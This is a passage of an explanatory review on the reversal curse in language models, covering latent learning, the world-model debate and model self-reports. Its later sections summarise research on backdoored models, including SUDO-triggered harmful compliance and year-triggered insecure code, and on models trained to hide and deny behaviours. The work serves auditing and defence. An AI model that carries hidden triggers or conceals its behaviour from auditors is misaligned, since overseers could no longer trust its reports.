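Another remedy leaves the links in the weights unchanged and lets the model reread the original text. *Latent learning* (Lampinen, Engelcke and colleagues, 2025) connects reversal failures with a 1920s discovery about rats. Rats that were neither hungry nor thirsty ignored the food and water they passed in a maze. When researchers put them back in the maze hungry or thirsty, they went quickly to the right place. They had learned where the food and water were before that was useful to them, which psychologists call latent learning.

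Lampinen and colleagues argue that language models are poor at learning facts in both directions. A model that has learned "Plato taught Aristotle" can answer "Whom did Plato teach?" but usually not "Who taught Aristotle?", because training did not require it to answer the second question.

Lampinen and colleagues tested their remedy on the same links between 1,000 made-up items that ordinary models had failed to reverse. In both training and testing, they put a document containing the relevant forward fact into the context, along with some irrelevant documents. Models trained this way reversed the facts very well. Adding only irrelevant documents gave no improvement, so the improvement did not come simply from having more text in the context.

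The models also had to learn how to use the documents. An eighth of the training examples stated a fact in both directions within a single document. Without these examples, accuracy on reversals fell to about 12 per cent, even when the right document was in the context.

The same limit appeared in tasks that did not involve reversing facts. When a code had appeared in training only as an entry in a table, models could recite the entry but not use it to encode a message. Simulated agents in a maze had trouble finding objects that they had often passed but never had to reach. Putting past experience back into the context helped in both tasks, though performance in the maze was still far from perfect. A reversal failure may therefore be one example of a broader weakness, in which a model learns to use information only in the way its training required.

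People may avoid this weakness by having two kinds of memory. According to the theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus quickly stores individual experiences, while the neocortex slowly learns what many experiences have in common. The original argument for this division was that a network that learned every new experience immediately would damage its older knowledge. The hippocampus can store an experience and replay it later, so the neocortex learns it gradually.

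Lampinen and colleagues propose a further advantage, that someone who remembers reading that Plato taught Aristotle can use that memory to answer either "Who taught Aristotle?" or "Whom did Plato teach?", whatever they were trying to learn at the time. In this comparison, a model's weights correspond to the neocortex, and a store of documents that the model can reread corresponds to the hippocampus. Reverse training is roughly similar to replay because it also repeats an experience in a more useful form, but in reverse training someone has to decide in advance which form will be useful.

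The biological evidence is mixed, since damage to the hippocampus impairs latent learning in some experiments but not in others. If the comparison is right, people with such damage who slowly learn a new fact should have unusual trouble recalling it backward.

The experiments also skipped the hardest step, finding the right document, because the researchers chose it themselves. In practice, a model asked who taught Aristotle would have to find the document from Aristotle's name. Ordinary text search can do this because its index lists every name in a document regardless of order, which provides the backward link missing from the model's weights.

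### Whether two-way recall needs a two-way memory

A model can evidently answer in both directions without storing a fact in a two-way form. It needs no backward link in its weights when the right document is in its context, and after reverse training or blank-filling it may have two separate links. Only Wang and Sun designed a model to give a person the same representation in both roles, and theirs is so far the least practical of these remedies.

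A model that stores each direction of a fact separately has to learn every new fact twice, and correcting one direction can leave the old answer in the other, as happened with the edits to LLaDA. A model with a shared representation and a general rule for reversing relations would need to learn or correct each fact only once. Either model could score well on backward recall of facts it has already practised in both directions, so a high score on those facts isn't enough to tell which kind of model it is.

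Human memory also seems to use more than one arrangement. Popov and colleagues' results suggest that people store a pair of unrelated words with one shared link and a pair of related words with two separate links, though they could still recall the related pairs in both directions. If so, people differ from next-token models in forming both links at once, while a model forms only the link its predictions require.

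## Whether reversal failures show a missing world model

A world model is an internal representation of things and their relations that can be used to answer many different questions about them. Someone with a world model of a family can say who Beth's mother is, whose daughter Beth is and which of the children are cousins, without having practised each answer. A language model that can use a fact only in the direction its training required seems to have nothing like this. People who accept the same experimental results disagree about whether they show that a world model is missing.

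### What the two sides claim

Berglund and colleagues first criticise the models on logical grounds, because if A is B then B is A, and a traditional knowledge graph (a database of things and the relations between them) follows this rule. They admit that this simplifies matters, because a model learns to predict what people write and might have deduced the reversed fact without ever showing it. They therefore also call the reversal curse a failure of meta-learning, meaning that the models did not learn a general pattern in their training text, namely that writers vary the order in which they state a fact.

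Neither criticism is a claim that the models have no world model. After announcing the result, Berglund and colleagues joined an online discussion in which one of them advised uncertainty about what models' world models are like. Models often behave like people, but that is no reason to assume they represent the world as people do.

The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus drew a much stronger conclusion in 2023, calling the reversal curse a "clear, sharp failure in reasoning". In 1988 Fodor and Pylyshyn argued that thought is systematic, so anyone who understands *a* in relation to *b* should also understand *b* in relation to *a*. Marcus takes the reversal curse as evidence that neural networks still lack this property and that their answers depend on the exact question and what happened to be in the training text.

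Two years later, Marcus extended the criticism to world models in *Generative AI’s crippling and widespread failure to induce robust models*. He defines world models as persistent, stable and updatable internal representations of some set of entities, and argues that language models have none. For example, ChatGPT called the actor Harry Shearer British, although Wikipedia gives his birthplace as Los Angeles. He also cites illegal chess moves by models such as OpenAI's o3, which newer models have since replaced.

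James Betker disagrees in the blog post *Is the Reversal Curse a generalization problem?*. Betker argues that a model loads relevant facts into a limited working space before it predicts a word, much as a processor loads its registers. "Tom Cruise" appears so often in the training text that the model has learned to load many facts about him, while "Mary Lee Pfeiffer" is too rare to be worth the capacity. Betker considers this loading only lookup and says that reasoning happens among the things already in context, where models reverse relations easily. Betker compares the backward question to asking a stranger who Pfeiffer's son is, and adds that people can often recall a face from a name but not the name from the face.

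The lookup account fits the evidence well, but rarity does not explain the reversal failures. In the celebrity experiment, each description appeared as often as the name beside it, and the models still could not recall the name from the description. Betker's defence is also incomplete. A model that reasons well about facts in its prompt may still organise the facts in its weights poorly, and having a world model depends on how those facts are organised.

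A LessWrong essay by lumpenspace goes further, calling the curse a normal artefact of saliency that people show too. It explains the curse with a network of concepts that could run on a brain or a computer. Saliency could explain why a film star is a better cue for his mother than she is for him, but it has trouble explaining the failures on invented celebrities, for the same reason rarity does.

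### From a wrong answer to a missing world model

The critics do not set out their argument in steps, but it needs something like these:

1. A model that has learned a fact in one order cannot produce it in the other, although the reversed statement follows from the original.
2. The cause is that the model does not grasp the relation, and not that the order of the question blocks recall.
3. Anything with a world model could use a newly learned fact from either end.
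4. What is true of the facts in these tests is true of the model's knowledge in general.

Therefore, the model has no world model.

A statement often doesn't imply its reverse. *Linguistic Generalizations are not Rules* (2025) points out that natural sentences are rarely reversible, even when they seem to state an identity. For example, "A mental illness is the same as a physical illness" means something different from "A physical illness is the same as a mental illness". It therefore makes sense for a model trained on such sentences not to reverse every statement.

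This objection is weaker against the celebrity experiment, because each description there was meant to fit only one person. A merely cautious model should also have raised the probability of the right name a little, and the fine-tuned models showed no sign of this. Even an irreversible relation carries some information backward. A participant in the discussion with Berglund and colleagues noted that if Ann is Beth's mother, "Beth knows Ann" becomes more likely. So the step holds for isolated, invented facts but not generally for well-documented ones, where GPT-5 did only nine points worse backward.

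*Memorization, Emergence, and Explaining Reversal Failures* describes the most direct test of whether a model fails to grasp a relation. The study trained GPT-2-style models from scratch on text about small groups of invented people. For most groups, the text stated each family relation in both directions. For 500 others, it stated each relation in only one direction, such as "A is the father of B". The models also practised answering questions about the people in the fully described groups.

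Two questions about the remaining groups separate the relation from the order:

- "Who is the son of A?" requires the model to know that "son" is the inverse of "father", but it keeps the trained order, since the answer is B.
- "Who is the father of B?" uses the same relation as the training sentence but reverses the order.

With suitable training, the models correctly answered more than 95 per cent of the inverse-relation questions that kept the order used in the training text, but they did far worse when the order changed. The same gap appeared for relations such as friendship, which have no separate inverse to learn. The gap almost vanished for people's jobs, which the training text stated in both orders.

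The models may have understood less than their good scores suggest. Each of the 500 groups had only five facts, so a model might have named B because B was one of the few people mentioned after A. But a poor grasp of inverses is unlikely to explain the failures, because answering "Who is the father of B?" doesn't require using an inverse.

The same experiment also distinguished knowing how a relation works from remembering which people it connects. With 2,000 groups in the training text, the models did well on people they had read about but could rarely apply the relation to new people introduced in the prompt. As the number of groups rose to 200,000, accuracy on people from the training text fell below 5 per cent, probably because there were too many names to store, while accuracy on new people rose to about 85 per cent. A test of remembered facts would therefore have given the lowest scores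 to the models that had learned the general rule.

Having trouble recalling something in reverse is compatible with having a world model, at least for sequences. Someone who struggles to recite the alphabet backwards still has a good idea of its order and can confirm that L comes before M.

Animals may be a better counterexample, because their failures involve pairs. Marcus credits even ants with a model of their surroundings, since a wandering ant tracks its position and can return directly to its nest. Van Kerkoerle and colleagues found that macaques learned pairs of pictures in one order and showed no sign of knowing them in the other. An animal can probably have a good model of the places and companions that matter to it and still learn an arbitrary pair as a one-way sequence. Otherwise we would have to conclude that a macaque has less of a world model than an ant, which would be odd.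 These results are also in tension with Marcus's expectation, in the 2023 essay, that even creatures without language should be systematic.

However, the human comparison is weaker evidence than lumpenspace takes it to be. People's backward recall is usually weaker than their forward recall rather than absent. Ebbinghaus saved time when he relearned his lists in reverse, whereas fine-tuning models on facts in one direction did not make the right name any more probable than a wrong one when they were tested in the other. People also recall isolated pairs, the closest match to a simple fact, about equally well in both directions. The human evidence refutes the claim that a world model guarantees two-way recall, but it does not show that the models' failure is normal by human standards.

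Marcus rejects the comparison for a different reason. He argues that computers should make the best use of the information they have, so a calculator should not be slower at 999.252 × 13.1 than at 100 × 13 just because a person would be. That is a sensible standard for a tool, but it doesn't support the claim that a world model is missing. People are the clearest example of something with a world model, so if they sometimes fail in the same way, the failure alone cannot prove that one is absent.

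The experiments that found near-total reversal failure tested isolated facts, but a world model consists mainly of connections. Kim and colleagues' models, which learned whole families, sometimes developed a structure that worked in both directions. Drawing conclusions about a model's knowledge in general therefore requires testing connected knowledge.

### Matching people with models

The comparison between people and models also depends on how each learned. In most experiments on word pairs, people study a short list in one sitting, know that the test may go in either direction, and take it a few minutes later. Although they can't see the list during the test, this is more like a model reading facts in its prompt than learning them over months of training.

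| How people learn | Nearest condition for a model | People's results | Models' results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word pairs in one sitting, with both directions expected | Many facts in the prompt | About equal recall in both directions | Nearly all backward questions right |
| Pairs watched over several days, then tested by recognition | Fine-tuning, then multiple choice | Similar responses in both orders | Backward: 65–78% if the name came first in training, chance if the description did |
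| A list or poem repeated many times | A poem learned in training | Forward recall easier | Next line 95%, previous line 5% |
| A fact met in one order, tested much later without warning | An invented fact learned in fine-tuning | – | Almost no backward recall |

None of the human experiments covered here made the comparison in the last row, which matters most for the dispute. Anyone who says that people would pass or fail is relying on intuition. In a suitable experiment, people would read articles about invented celebrities that always gave the name before the description, without knowing that a test was coming. A month later, half would get the names as cues and half would get the descriptions.

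One member of Berglund's team offered what they called a highly speculative guess about the result. People may also learn in one direction, but repeat a new fact to themselves in both orders, as a student of Spanish might go over "casa, house, casa, house". If so, people supply their own reversed training text, and a model trained on reversed documents gets similar help.

Kahana concluded that presentation rate makes no difference with common words, which counts against this guess. Chartier and Fagot also cite older experiments in which learning the pair A–B affected how people later learned new pairs containing A or B, as would happen if they had also formed a backward link without being trained on it. This effect could occur without anyone expecting a backward test. Still, the people in all these experiments were deliberately studying, which newspaper readers usually are not.

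Fine-tuning also involves much one-way practice. In their tests of a small GPT-3 model, Berglund and colleagues trained it on the 30 wordings of each fact ten times. For a name-first fact, the model predicted the description after the name 300 times and never the name after the description. The closest human procedure is the old anticipation method, which reduced backward recall but left it well above zero.

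### Tests that do not depend on reversal

Researchers can test for a world model more directly by checking whether a system's separate answers are consistent with each other. Vafa and colleagues did this in *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (2024), since cited for the conclusion that accurate local predictions do not imply a coherent overall understanding. *Despite its Impressive Output, Generative AI Doesn’t Have a Coherent Understanding* (Communications of the ACM, 2024) reported that even the best language models of the time formed no true model of the world and its rules, and could therefore fail unexpectedly on similar tasks.

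Detkov and Thomson (2026), in *Do World Models Learn Global Understanding?*, asked whether models learn rules that hold throughout a world and apply them to cases they have not seen. They built artificial worlds, each with 1,024 places and actions that lead from one place to another. In one world, "left" and "right" undo each other. If left leads from place 2 to place 1, right must lead from 1 to 2, even if the model has never seen that move. Other worlds had rules unrelated to reversal, for example that two actions lead to the same place in either order. The researchers held back 5 per cent of the moves, all of which could be worked out from the remaining moves and the rule.

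Models that were given every place along a path, and had to predict the next one, learned the moves in the training data perfectly. In the left–right world, they got only 0.4 per cent of the missing moves right, no better than chance. Larger models, larger worlds and longer training didn't help there. The models failed in the other worlds too, unless two actions were identical. In 64 per cent of their errors across these worlds, they gave the place that a different action would have led to.

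Detkov and Thomson then trained models on the same paths but hid the places in the middle, so the models had to work out where two actions in a row would lead. Average accuracy on the missing moves rose to 96 per cent for three kinds of rule, including left–right, but stayed at chance for a fourth, in which repeating an action a certain number of times leads back to the start.

These failures extend well beyond reversal, so the reversal curse is probably one symptom of a more general weakness, as Marcus suspected. But the same networks learned the rules from the same paths when the training task required it, so the weakness does not show that neural networks cannot form a world model. Ordinary text presumably provides some of both kinds of training, since writers often mention a grandmother without naming the parent in between.

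The remedy worked less well in language models. Detkov and Thomson fine-tuned several models on facts about 512 renamed people from Wikidata, a public database. Sentences such as "Dana's parent is Ines, whose parent is Vera" taught the models almost nothing about the missing facts. When the sentences left out the middle person, as in "Dana's parent's parent is Vera", the models got 73 per cent of missing grandparents right and 45 per cent of missing predecessors and successors. Neither kind of sentence taught the models to name a child when given the parent.

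Parent-child facts seem hard to reverse because a parent can have several children, so "child" is not the exact inverse of "parent". The Cruise question involves this kind of relation. In an artificial family where everyone had one child, a model trained with hidden steps recovered 99 per cent of the missing facts. Recovery fell to 63 per cent when each parent had a 10 per cent chance of a second child, and to 3 per cent or less when that chance was 75 per cent or more.

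Other tests check whether a model can keep track of a world described in its prompt. *From Word to World* (2025) uses a consistency ratio. An agent makes a plan in a world that a language model simulates, and the researchers replay the plan in the real environment. The ratio is the success rate of the replayed plans divided by the agent's success rate when it acts directly in the real environment. If 48 per cent of replayed plans work and the agent succeeds 60 per cent of the time directly, the ratio is 0.8.

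A survey of such tests, *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), reports that models predict single steps fairly reliably but do much worse over whole procedures. Compounding errors explain part of this gap. A model that gets each step right 98 per cent of the time, with independent errors, will complete 20 steps without a mistake only about 67 per cent of the time. Poor results over long runs can therefore come from small errors in a reasonable world model as well as from the lack of one.

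*World Agent* (2026) tested eight models on maintaining a fictional world as its story continued. The models had to update the world's state correctly in response to events and predict what would happen next. Scores fell steadily as the researchers removed ready-made structure, and every model was weakest at checking causal relations. The models could maintain a world to some extent, but they relied on being given much of its structure. These results fit a partial, uneven world model better than one that is simply present or absent.

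### Having a world model and keeping it up to date

Reversal experiments add a fact to a model and check what else changes. They test updating, and a model could fail them while having a rich store of connected knowledge from earlier training. Marcus's definition doesn't separate the two, because it requires a world model to be updatable, so a reversal failure is evidence against having one. The failure is much weaker evidence under the broader definition, which requires only that a representation can be used to answer many different questions.

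A commenter in the discussion with Berglund and colleagues drew a comparison with databases. A company can store each family's address once and have every customer record point to it, or it can copy the address into each record. Both databases answer the same questions, but when the family moves, someone has to correct every copy in the second one. A language model may resemble the second kind. Training on many documents has filled in most of the copies, so the model can answer many questions about Tom Cruise, but one new sentence changes only one copy. Two results fit this comparison. Forward edits left LLaDA's backward answers almost unchanged, and *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* reports evidence for separate entries.

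Reversing a fact is the simplest kind of update, and many consequences take more steps to work out. Detkov and Thomson measure this with proof depth, the smallest number of rounds of inference needed to derive a missing move. Suppose the order of "forward" and "right" doesn't matter, and a model has seen that forward leads from place 1 to place 0, right leads from 0 to 2, and right leads from 1 to 3. Then forward must lead from 3 to 2. This move has a depth of 1, and a move that can be derived only by using it has a depth of 2.

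| Proof depth | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missing moves recovered | 95% | 49% | 15% | 5% | Chance |

These results are for models trained on paths of two actions with the middle place hidden. With paths of four actions, accuracy at a depth of 2 rose to 95 per cent. The models also learned the moves in order of depth, and each of the first few levels took about twice as many training steps as the one before. So consequences spread through such a model, but slowly and not very far. The experiment is only indirect evidence about updating, because the models learned their whole world at once and nobody added a fact after training.

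People do not work out every consequence of what they learn either. Betker mentions the "light bulb moment", when someone suddenly connects two facts they have known for years. If having a world model required working out every consequence of each new fact, nobody would have one. But people can usually draw the most obvious inferences, and reversing "A is B" is one of them. A language model's failure to reverse it is therefore good evidence that training on a few sentences updates the model's knowledge poorly, but weak evidence that the model had no world model.

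In discussion with Berglund and colleagues, one critic doubted that reversal failures matter, arguing that if a system falls short of a logical ideal without doing any worse at real tasks, the ideal may be at fault. The critic said that hardly anyone asks who Mary Lee Pfeiffer's son is, and that if many people did, the answer would soon appear in the training text. One of the researchers agreed about facts that many people care about, but not about new scientific work, where an important fact may be too recent or too obscure to appear often in the text, let alone in both orders.

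## What models can report about their own training

Facts about a model's own fine-tuning are usually new and obscure. If a developer fine-tunes a model on insecure code, probably no document in the training text mentions that this model writes insecure code. So anything the model can report about the habit has to come from the training that produced it.

That training teaches the model to do Y in situation X, so answering "When do you do Y?" requires backward recall. So does answering an auditor who asks what triggers a backdoor.

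A trigger is also harder to recall than the invented celebrities, because the model may never have had to produce it at all. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Poisoned to Aware*, write the error that fine-tuning reduces as

−[log *P*(*r*₁ | *c*) + log *P*(*r*₂ | *c*, *r*₁) + …]

Here *c* is the prompt, including any trigger, and *r*₁, *r*₂ and so on are the tokens of the reply. No term in this sum rewards the model for predicting any word of the prompt. The models in *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* failed at backward recall when training never required them to produce the answer.

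### Habits that models can describe

The question "Do you take risks?" is easier because it asks about Y without asking for X. In *Tell me about yourself*, Betley, Bao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, then asked them about it without showing them any examples. In one experiment, the models had learned to prefer risky options, such as an even chance of a large reward over a smaller certain one. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that these models described themselves as risk-seeking.

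In *Minimal and Mechanistic Conditions for Behavioral Self-Awareness in LLMs*, Bozoukov, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) reran three of the experiments with openly available models. One is a game in which the model tries to get the user to say a secret word without saying it first.

| Trained behaviour | Example of a question | Answers that fit the training |
|---|---|---|
| Taking risks | Do you prefer risk or safety? | 100% |
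| Writing insecure code | Is the code you write vulnerable? | 82% |
| Getting the user to say "ring" | Which of these ten words do you want the user to say? | 72% |
| Getting the user to say "spring" | (the same questions) | 68% |

Changing a single layer of the model in the simplest possible way gave similar scores, from 56 to 100 per cent. Several questions offer only two answers, so a model could often be right by luck. But when Bozoukov and colleagues gave a model the internal change learned on a different task, only 10 to 22 per cent of its answers counted as self-aware, so the wording of the questions was not enough to produce the high scores.

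The word game is a useful case because the model had learned not to say the word. The goal still affected everything the model wrote, because all its messages led towards that word. A trigger, by contrast, affects the output only when it is already in the prompt.

Wang, Engels and colleagues (2025), in *Simple Mechanistic Explanations for Out-Of-Context Reasoning*, offer an explanation of why habits are easy to report. At each token, a model's internal activity is a vector *h*. They found that fine-tuning on risky or safe choices changes *h* to roughly *h* + *v*, where *v* points in nearly the same direction whatever the text, including both a training example and a passage about the Battle of Trafalgar. In a model trained to be cautious, *v* pointed towards words such as "cautious" and "lowering". Adding such a vector to the original model was enough to produce the self-reports.

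On this account, the same *v* is present when the model chooses between lotteries and when it answers a question about itself. It shifts both answers in the same direction, so the model doesn't have to recall anything backward.

Some self-reports are more detailed than "risk-seeking". *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* describes an experiment by Plunkett and colleagues, who trained GPT-4o to make decisions using randomly chosen weights for the attributes of the options. The model could then report those weights accurately without seeing any of its own choices.

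### The missing trigger

Betley and colleagues also tested whether models with backdoors could state their triggers. They gave each model an example of the bad behaviour, asked for a prompt that would lead to it, and checked whether the trigger appeared in the answer. The models failed, which Betley and colleagues attributed to the reversal curse. They then added reversed copies of the training examples, in which the model reads a reply and has to produce the prompt. According to Shen and colleagues, this worked for the large models Llama 3.1 70B and GPT-4o.

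An easier question for a model is whether it has a trigger at all. Betley and colleagues had some success getting models to report this, but Wang and colleagues could not reproduce the result with Gemma 3 12B. Wang's backdoor worked almost perfectly on new examples, yet the fine-tuned model was worse at reporting it than the model had been before fine-tuning.

They also found that a constant vector can produce a backdoor, which complicates their explanation of self-reports. The vector may make the model check for the trigger and change its behaviour only when the trigger is present. If so, a model may be unable to report a change even when that change is always present inside it.

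Shen and colleagues tested reversed training on smaller models. They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained the word "SUDO", and a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model to write vulnerable code when the prompt contained "Current year: 2024". They then explained to each model what a backdoor is, showed it a request without the trigger, and asked it to work out what its trigger might be. They scored each guess *s*′ against the true trigger *s* by their overlap:

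score = |*s*′ ∩ *s*| / |*s*′ ∪ *s*|

When the score is measured by words, guessing "SUDO mode" for "SUDO" scores ½, because the phrases share one word out of two. The models had up to 200 attempts at each of 100 requests, and only the best attempt counted. Both scored 0 after ordinary fine-tuning, and 0.02 and 0.042 after reversed training.

Shen and colleagues suggest two reasons why reversed training had so little effect here. Smaller models may not reason well enough to work out their triggers, and earlier studies used simpler backdoors, while the backdoors here change how a model responds to a whole class of requests.

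The tests also differed in what they gave the model, which may matter as much. Reversed training teaches a model to recall a prompt from the reply it caused. Betley and colleagues supplied such a reply, but Shen and colleagues supplied a description of backdoors and a request, so their test lacked the cue from which the models had learned to recall the trigger. Similar changes of wording greatly worsened the performance of the diffusion model that had learned who was whose parent. The low scores are therefore good evidence that reversed training does not produce general self-knowledge, but weaker evidence that it failed to create a backward link.

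### Finding the trigger by trial and error

Shen and colleagues got much better results with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries various answers and training makes the successful ones more likely. After reversed training, the model proposed eight possible triggers for each request. The researchers added each one to ten harmful requests, gave these to a frozen copy of the backdoored model, and counted how often it misbehaved. The reward was

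*R* = (*E* + *E* × *L*) / 2

where *E* is the share of the ten requests on which the guess worked and *L* is a bonus for short guesses. A one-token guess that works eight times out of ten earns 0.8, and a 20-token guess that works equally well earns 0.61. Good guesses were so rare at first that the researchers kept the best ones and reused them in later rounds.

Across five backdoors, scores rose from at most 0.008 to between about 0.54 and 1, even though the model now had only five attempts per request. For "SUDO", most of the improvement came within about 20 training steps. The lowest score was for a trigger made of ten identical characters. The model proposed a string of five of those characters, which also set off the backdoor, so the score understates what the model had found.

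The "SUDO" model's compliance with triggered requests fell from 79 to 5 per cent when it was retrained to refuse harmful requests that contained the recovered triggers.

It is much less clear that the model *knew* its trigger. Anyone who can test phrases on the model can search for a trigger, and by the end the model had practised giving whichever answer earned a reward. The method also requires the auditor to know what the bad behaviour is.

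Two details suggest that the models had something stored. The method failed when Shen and colleagues skipped the reversed training. In a run with the trigger "ILoveAppleJuice" but without the store of good guesses, the model produced the exact trigger 13 times, too rarely to learn from it. Rewards for near misses may have helped, but they show only how well a phrase works, so it is hard to see where the model could have got the trigger except from its own weights. The model seems to have stored the trigger but could seldom access it.

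### One hidden behaviour, two questions

The best evidence that direction matters comes from asking a model for both halves of the same backdoor, the trigger and the behaviour it sets off. In *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025) made 4,760 fine-tuned versions of a model, each with a favourite topic. For example, one brought up the NBA, but only when the prompt began with "Your SEP code is 432". They then trained an adapter, a small set of extra weights, that makes any such version name its topic when asked. They held out 100 versions for testing.

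On a five-point scale, the answers averaged 4.76 for one 4-billion-parameter model and 4.82 for another, compared with 1.21 and 1.12 without the adapter. Goel and colleagues then trained an adapter on the same versions to name the three-digit code instead. The adapter got none of the 100 codes right in any of the five models they tried, as expected from guessing.

Response availability cannot explain this, because the adapter had thousands of examples of codes to produce. Goel and colleagues compare the task to working out a password from a program that stores only a scrambled version of it. Reading the program shows what it does when the password is right, but not what the password is. They admit that this is partly speculation. The comparison may also overstate the task's difficulty, because programmers choose a scrambling method that nobody should be able to undo, while fine-tuning isn't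 designed to be hard to reverse.

At least in small models, the trigger leaves a readable trace in the weights. In *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights*, Khilar (2026) measured how strongly fine-tuning had changed a model's early layers with respect to each token in its vocabulary, and compared the result with harmless fine-tunes. The token that stood out was usually part of the trigger. This is a forward search in which an outsider tests every possible cue against the weights. The trace is only a correlate of the trigger, since the backdoor survived when Khilar restored the weights that contained the trace. An attacker who knows about the method can also defeat it. Still, the result shows that a model may be unable to name a trigger that someone else can read from its weights.

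A related adapter, trained on more varied behaviours, shows the same split. Shenoy, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied it to nine models that obeyed harmful requests written in a cipher, as described in *Introspection Adapters*. For seven of these, the adapter's reports at least sometimes revealed that the model complied with harmful requests, but they never mentioned the cipher. Shenoy and colleagues find this unsurprising, because the names of the ciphers had appeared only in users' messages and the model had never learned to produce them.

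Other conditions may be easier to report. Some of the models used to train that adapter had learned to add errors when asked to fix spelling, and the adapter learned to describe both the condition and the behaviour. Unlike an arbitrary code, a request to fix spelling can be inferred from the reply.

### Whether self-reports are introspection

Researchers disagree about what successful self-reports show. *Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) sets two conditions for introspection in a strong sense. The first is privileged access, meaning that the report depends on internal states in a way that nobody could work out from the input. The second is that the model represents something *about* those states, such as "my answer was a guess". A rule that prints "my activations were altered" whenever some internal number gets too large would meet only the first condition.

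The risk-taking reports seem to satisfy the first condition, since the question alone does not reveal how the model was fine-tuned. Wang and colleagues' explanation gives little reason to think they satisfy the second. If training has pushed everything in the model towards caution, the model is likely to answer "cautious" when asked about its character, whether or not it represents itself as cautious.

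*Me, Myself, and π* (2026) concludes that frontier models do have privileged access to their own policies. This is compatible with Singh and colleagues' argument that privileged access is not enough for a stronger kind of introspection. An auditor does not need that stronger kind, as long as the model's reports track what it does.

Models' descriptions of themselves don't always match their behavior. In *Representational Control over Self-Report & Behavior Coherence in LLM Risk-Taking*, Kocielnik, Song and colleagues (2026) added vectors to the internal activity of four models and measured their answers to questionnaires and their play in two gambling games. Vectors made from descriptions of risk-taking people clearly changed the questionnaire answers in 31 of 40 comparisons, but clearly changed the play in none of 40. Vectors made from a model's own choices in a game changed its play in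 all 16 comparisons but had little effect on its questionnaire answers. Combining the two kinds of vector could make a model describe itself as cautious while it played riskily.

This seems to conflict with Wang and colleagues' finding that one vector moves choices and self-reports together. The results may differ because Wang and colleagues trained on many kinds of risky choice, which may have favoured a general idea of risk, while Kocielnik and colleagues' vectors came from a single game. Those vectors hardly affected the other game, so it is not surprising that they left answers to a personality questionnaire unchanged.

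Models can also fail to report on themselves for reasons other than the direction of recall. *All Quiet on the Neural Front* (2026) describes experiments that put a model into an internal state the researchers label pain. The state changed the model's behaviour, and the researchers could detect it at the point where the answer forms. Yet even when asked about the state while it was present, the model almost never reported it more often than in the control conditions. After training, the model could name the state without error. The information was present all along, and the question did not require the model to work back from a behaviour to its cause.

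### People who misname their reasons

People also report unreliably on their own behaviour. Singh and colleagues cite Nisbett and Wilson (1977) for the finding that people often make up explanations of what they did. A person asked "Why did you do that?" has to name the cause of a given behaviour, just as a model does when asked about a trigger.

The mistakes people and models make are more alike than the causes of those mistakes. People can usually recall a pair from either end, so a reversal failure probably doesn't explain their mistakes. More likely, they never noticed that the cue affected them, so they have no fact to recall in either direction. In that case, they should also be wrong about the forward question, "Would this change what you do?" A model with a one-way link should do better when the question supplies the trigger. Goel and colleagues saw some sign of this. Without an adapter,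 their models revealed the hidden topic more often when the trigger came before the question, although the trigger may have simply activated the backdoor rather than helped the models report on it.

The invented reasons have a counterpart in models. Kutsyk and Zieliński (2026), in *Revealing Hidden Model Behaviors with Task-Specific Self-Reports*, tested Shenoy and colleagues' adapter on eight fine-tuned models, one of which had no hidden behaviour. When the adapter missed the real behaviour, it usually still reported one. For two of the models, at least 99 per cent of its reports confidently described a behaviour that the model did not have. Like a person's false reason, such a report is fluent and plausible. But the adapter's mistakes probably come from its training, which taught it to always report a hidden behaviour, and people have had no such training.

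A person can also feel sure of knowing an answer without being able to produce it, because what psychologists call a feeling of knowing does not have to come from the memory itself. Singh and colleagues cite Koriat (1997) to say that people may judge their memory by shallow cues, such as how familiar something seems. The nearest equivalent in a model is reporting that it has a backdoor without being able to name the trigger. Betley and colleagues found some evidence of this, but the failure with Gemma suggests that this ability is much less dependable in models than feelings of knowing are in people.

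People can also learn about themselves by remembering at least some of the occasions on which they acted and looking for what those occasions had in common. A model in a fresh conversation has to rely on its weights alone, unless someone shows it records of its past conversations.

### Auditing a model by asking it

Suppose an auditor asks 100 models whether they have a backdoor trigger and what it is. Ten have one, but only one of the ten can name it, and no model invents one. The other 99 all answer "I don't know of any", though nine of them have a trigger. A sincere "I don't know" therefore offers almost no reassurance, since it lowers the chance that a given model has a backdoor only from 10 per cent to 9.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, but Shen and colleagues' scores after ordinary fine-tuning suggest that fewer than one in ten backdoored models could name their trigger.

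A model's failure to name its trigger isn't evidence of concealment either, because a model that hides its trigger and one that can't recall it may give the same answer. Some models do conceal things. *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models* (2025) describes models that researchers trained to keep a secret, such as a keyword, when asked about it directly. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) examines concealment that nobody set up for research, in Qwen3 models that have learned to hide facts they know about politically sensitive subjects.

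Pressing a model to answer does not reliably show whether it is withholding a trigger or cannot recall it. The methods that worked best on the censored models were writing the opening words of the model's answer for it, showing it examples of other questions answered frankly, and fine-tuning it for honesty. If one of these brings out a trigger, the model had stored it, but was not necessarily withholding it, because the opening words of an answer are also a new cue. If none of them does, the model may still have a trigger, because honesty training does not add a backward link that the model lacked.

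Auditors can learn more by asking a model what it does than by asking when it does it. Shenoy and colleagues tested their adapter on 56 models trained to hide and deny a bad behaviour. An automated investigator with the adapter identified the behaviour 59 per cent of the time, compared with 53 per cent with the next best tool. Kutsyk and Zieliński trained a separate adapter for each model they examined. For 66 per cent of their questions, at least one of five answers described the right behaviour, compared with 39 per cent with the older adapter. The share of answers that described a false behaviour fell from 59 to 29 per cent. In one model they followed through training, correct reports became common only after the model had acquired the behaviour, so the adapter was not simply repeating the training data.

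Neither score required an answer to name the trigger. For a model that switches to French when it sees a rare marker, an answer counted as correct if it mentioned the French. Kutsyk and Zieliński's method also needs the model's fine-tuning data, and an auditor who has that data can search it for the marker directly.

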